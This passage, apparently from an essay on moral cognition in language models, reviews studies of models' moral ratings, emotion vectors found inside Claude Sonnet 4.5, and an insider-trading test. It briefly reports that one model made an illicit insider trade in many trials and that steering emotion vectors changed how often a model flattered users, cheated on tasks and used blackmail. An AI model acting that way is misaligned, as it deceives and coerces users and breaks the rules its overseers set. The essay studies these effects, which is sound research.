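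The averages, then, have some structure, though not quite the human one. Most models responded most strongly to the good consequences, whereas in a survey of 132 people, family ties made the largest difference (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and consequences (8). The survey covered only 20 scenarios, but it counts against the simplest idea of what models do, that they copy whatever moves us.

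These results also bear on whether language models value anything, at least on the thin account, which requires only that a thing have a stable weight in one's choices. In a further test, Libert and colleagues gave seven older models the chance to trade on an insider tip and varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5 per cent of trials at the lowest setting and 53 per cent at a middle one. Honest dealing, or perhaps obedience to the rules, had a stable weight in the first three models' choices in this scenario. It is hard to say that DeepSeek valued either, since a change in temperature made it about ten times as likely to cheat.

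### Emotion concepts inside a model

Predicting what people will write requires some understanding of what they feel, because a frustrated customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for this understanding inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

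The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, 1,200 for each emotion. While a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers. For desperation, for example, the researchers averaged these lists over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the difference an emotion vector, a direction in which the numbers move when desperation is relevant.

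The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams changed the vectors' responses.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector ranked low.

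This could have been a coincidence, so they added a vector while the model read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an evenly matched alternative from 50 to about 77 per cent. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks and used blackmail.

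Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and say they don't imply subjective experience. The states also differ from human moods. The vectors track whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text, which may be the user's or a story character's. The researchers found no lasting activity corresponding to a mood of the assistant's own, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

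Zare thinks the experiment shows that the model's states have causal influence, but not that they play the whole role of an emotion. Nobody has shown that these states coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, as a hiker's fear does. Zare also points out that we judge emotions by whether they are appropriate rather than by truth, the standard for beliefs. Finding a vector for anger doesn't tell us whether the model can distinguish justified from unjustified anger.

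The experiment on preferences measured what the model preferred to do, not what it judged to be wrong. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) measured moral judgments but, unlike that experiment, added the emotion to the story being judged. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" or "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

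Positive emotions usually raised the ratings, and negative ones usually lowered them. Small models' ratings changed most. Qwen-3-8B rated the joyful versions 1.21 points higher on average and the unhappy ones 1.15 points lower, while GPT-5.1's ratings moved by only 0.12 and 0.24. Another set of stories included both reasonable claims, such as expecting your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, and unreasonable ones, such as expecting him to do so because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion made models rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20 per cent of groups.

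Four people who rated 100 of the situations did not show this pattern. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Four people are too few to tell us much, especially since their ratings differed considerably. Whether the emotion should affect the ratings is also debatable. Remorse raised the models' ratings, and we often judge people less harshly when they are sorry, but that is usually a judgement about the person, and remorse doesn't change what happens to the dogs in the shelter.

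Neither experiment is evidence that a model feels anything. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, the joy belongs to an imaginary person buying a dog. In the Claude experiment, the state affects what the model does, but an unfelt state could do the same, so the result would not satisfy sentimentalists who require felt emotions. It is more interesting for those who care only about what emotions do, because it suggests that a system can acquire something with part of an emotion's function just by learning to predict people who have emotions.

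### Do models judge, or borrow our judgements?

Someone who thinks that moral concepts require neither feeling nor caring can cite many of these results. Models apply moral words to new stories, give reasons for their verdicts, and list considerations that philosophers overlooked. This is much of what Hills requires for moral understanding. If models do this without feeling anything, Rodogno is mistaken to think that only beings with moral emotions can fully grasp what "wrong" means.

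We don't know that models feel nothing, and we can be even less sure that they care about nothing. On the thin account of valuing, a model that never takes the insider tip may already count as caring about something. So we can't yet cite a model that judges well as an example of judgement without caring.

The other reading is that models borrow the judgements of people who have both feelings and concerns. A man who had lost his sense of taste could read ten thousand restaurant reviews and then advise people well about what to order, even from a new menu, but he would be relying on other people's sense of taste. This reading fits the finding that models match people best where people agree, and it fits the small models' excellent lists. It also fits the way models' answers shift under rewording, though we would expect the same shifts if models were making their own judgements poorly.

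"Borrowing" can mean two things, however. A model may have learned its moral concepts from people and now use them by itself, as children do when they grow up. Or each verdict may be only a prediction of what people would say or approve of. The model would lack verdicts of its own only in the second case. The results on unfamiliar stories suggest that models do more than repeat remembered answers, but a good enough predictor could handle them too.

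Even if language models have acquired moral concepts from human text, this cannot show that beings without feelings could have formed those concepts themselves, because people with feelings wrote the text.

Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgement with arithmetic, where a machine that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller. To help tell whether a model judges moral cases or only predicts people's verdicts, we could look for cases where most people are swayed by something they disown on reflection. For example, some people disown the influence of whether an agent used his own muscles when they learn how much it affects their verdicts. A predictor should give the popular verdict, while a judge should be able to drop it once someone points out the mistake, and then correct similar verdicts without help.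 The cases would have to be unfamiliar to the model, since it may also have read philosophers' corrections of the well-known ones.

Researchers could also look inside the model. The experiments on Claude show that they can find a concept in a model and strengthen it. They might try to find the model's representations of the victim's suffering and of other people's disapproval, and change one at a time. The model would be predicting people's reactions if its verdict on the punch followed the expected disapproval even when nobody was hurt, but it would be responding to what matters morally if the verdict followed the suffering even when the crowd was cheering.

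In a similar experiment, researchers could weaken the emotion vectors. If the model still gave the same verdicts for the same reasons, its judgements would not depend even on emotion-like states. If it began to answer like the patients with frontal damage, whose answers were unusual only when rules conflicted, its judgements would depend partly on those states, whether or not it felt them.

The most direct test would be to train a model on text with no moral or emotional language, teach it the word "wrong" from a few examples of hitting, and see whether it extended the word to biting and to broken promises. This would be very hard because ordinary language is full of moral opinions. Words like "thief" and "betray" imply that someone did wrong, and a history book without such words would make little sense. An easier test would be to train a model only on text written before a certain date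 and check whether it ever objected to a practice that every writer in the collection accepted. If it objected for a good reason, it could not simply have borrowed the objection from those writers.
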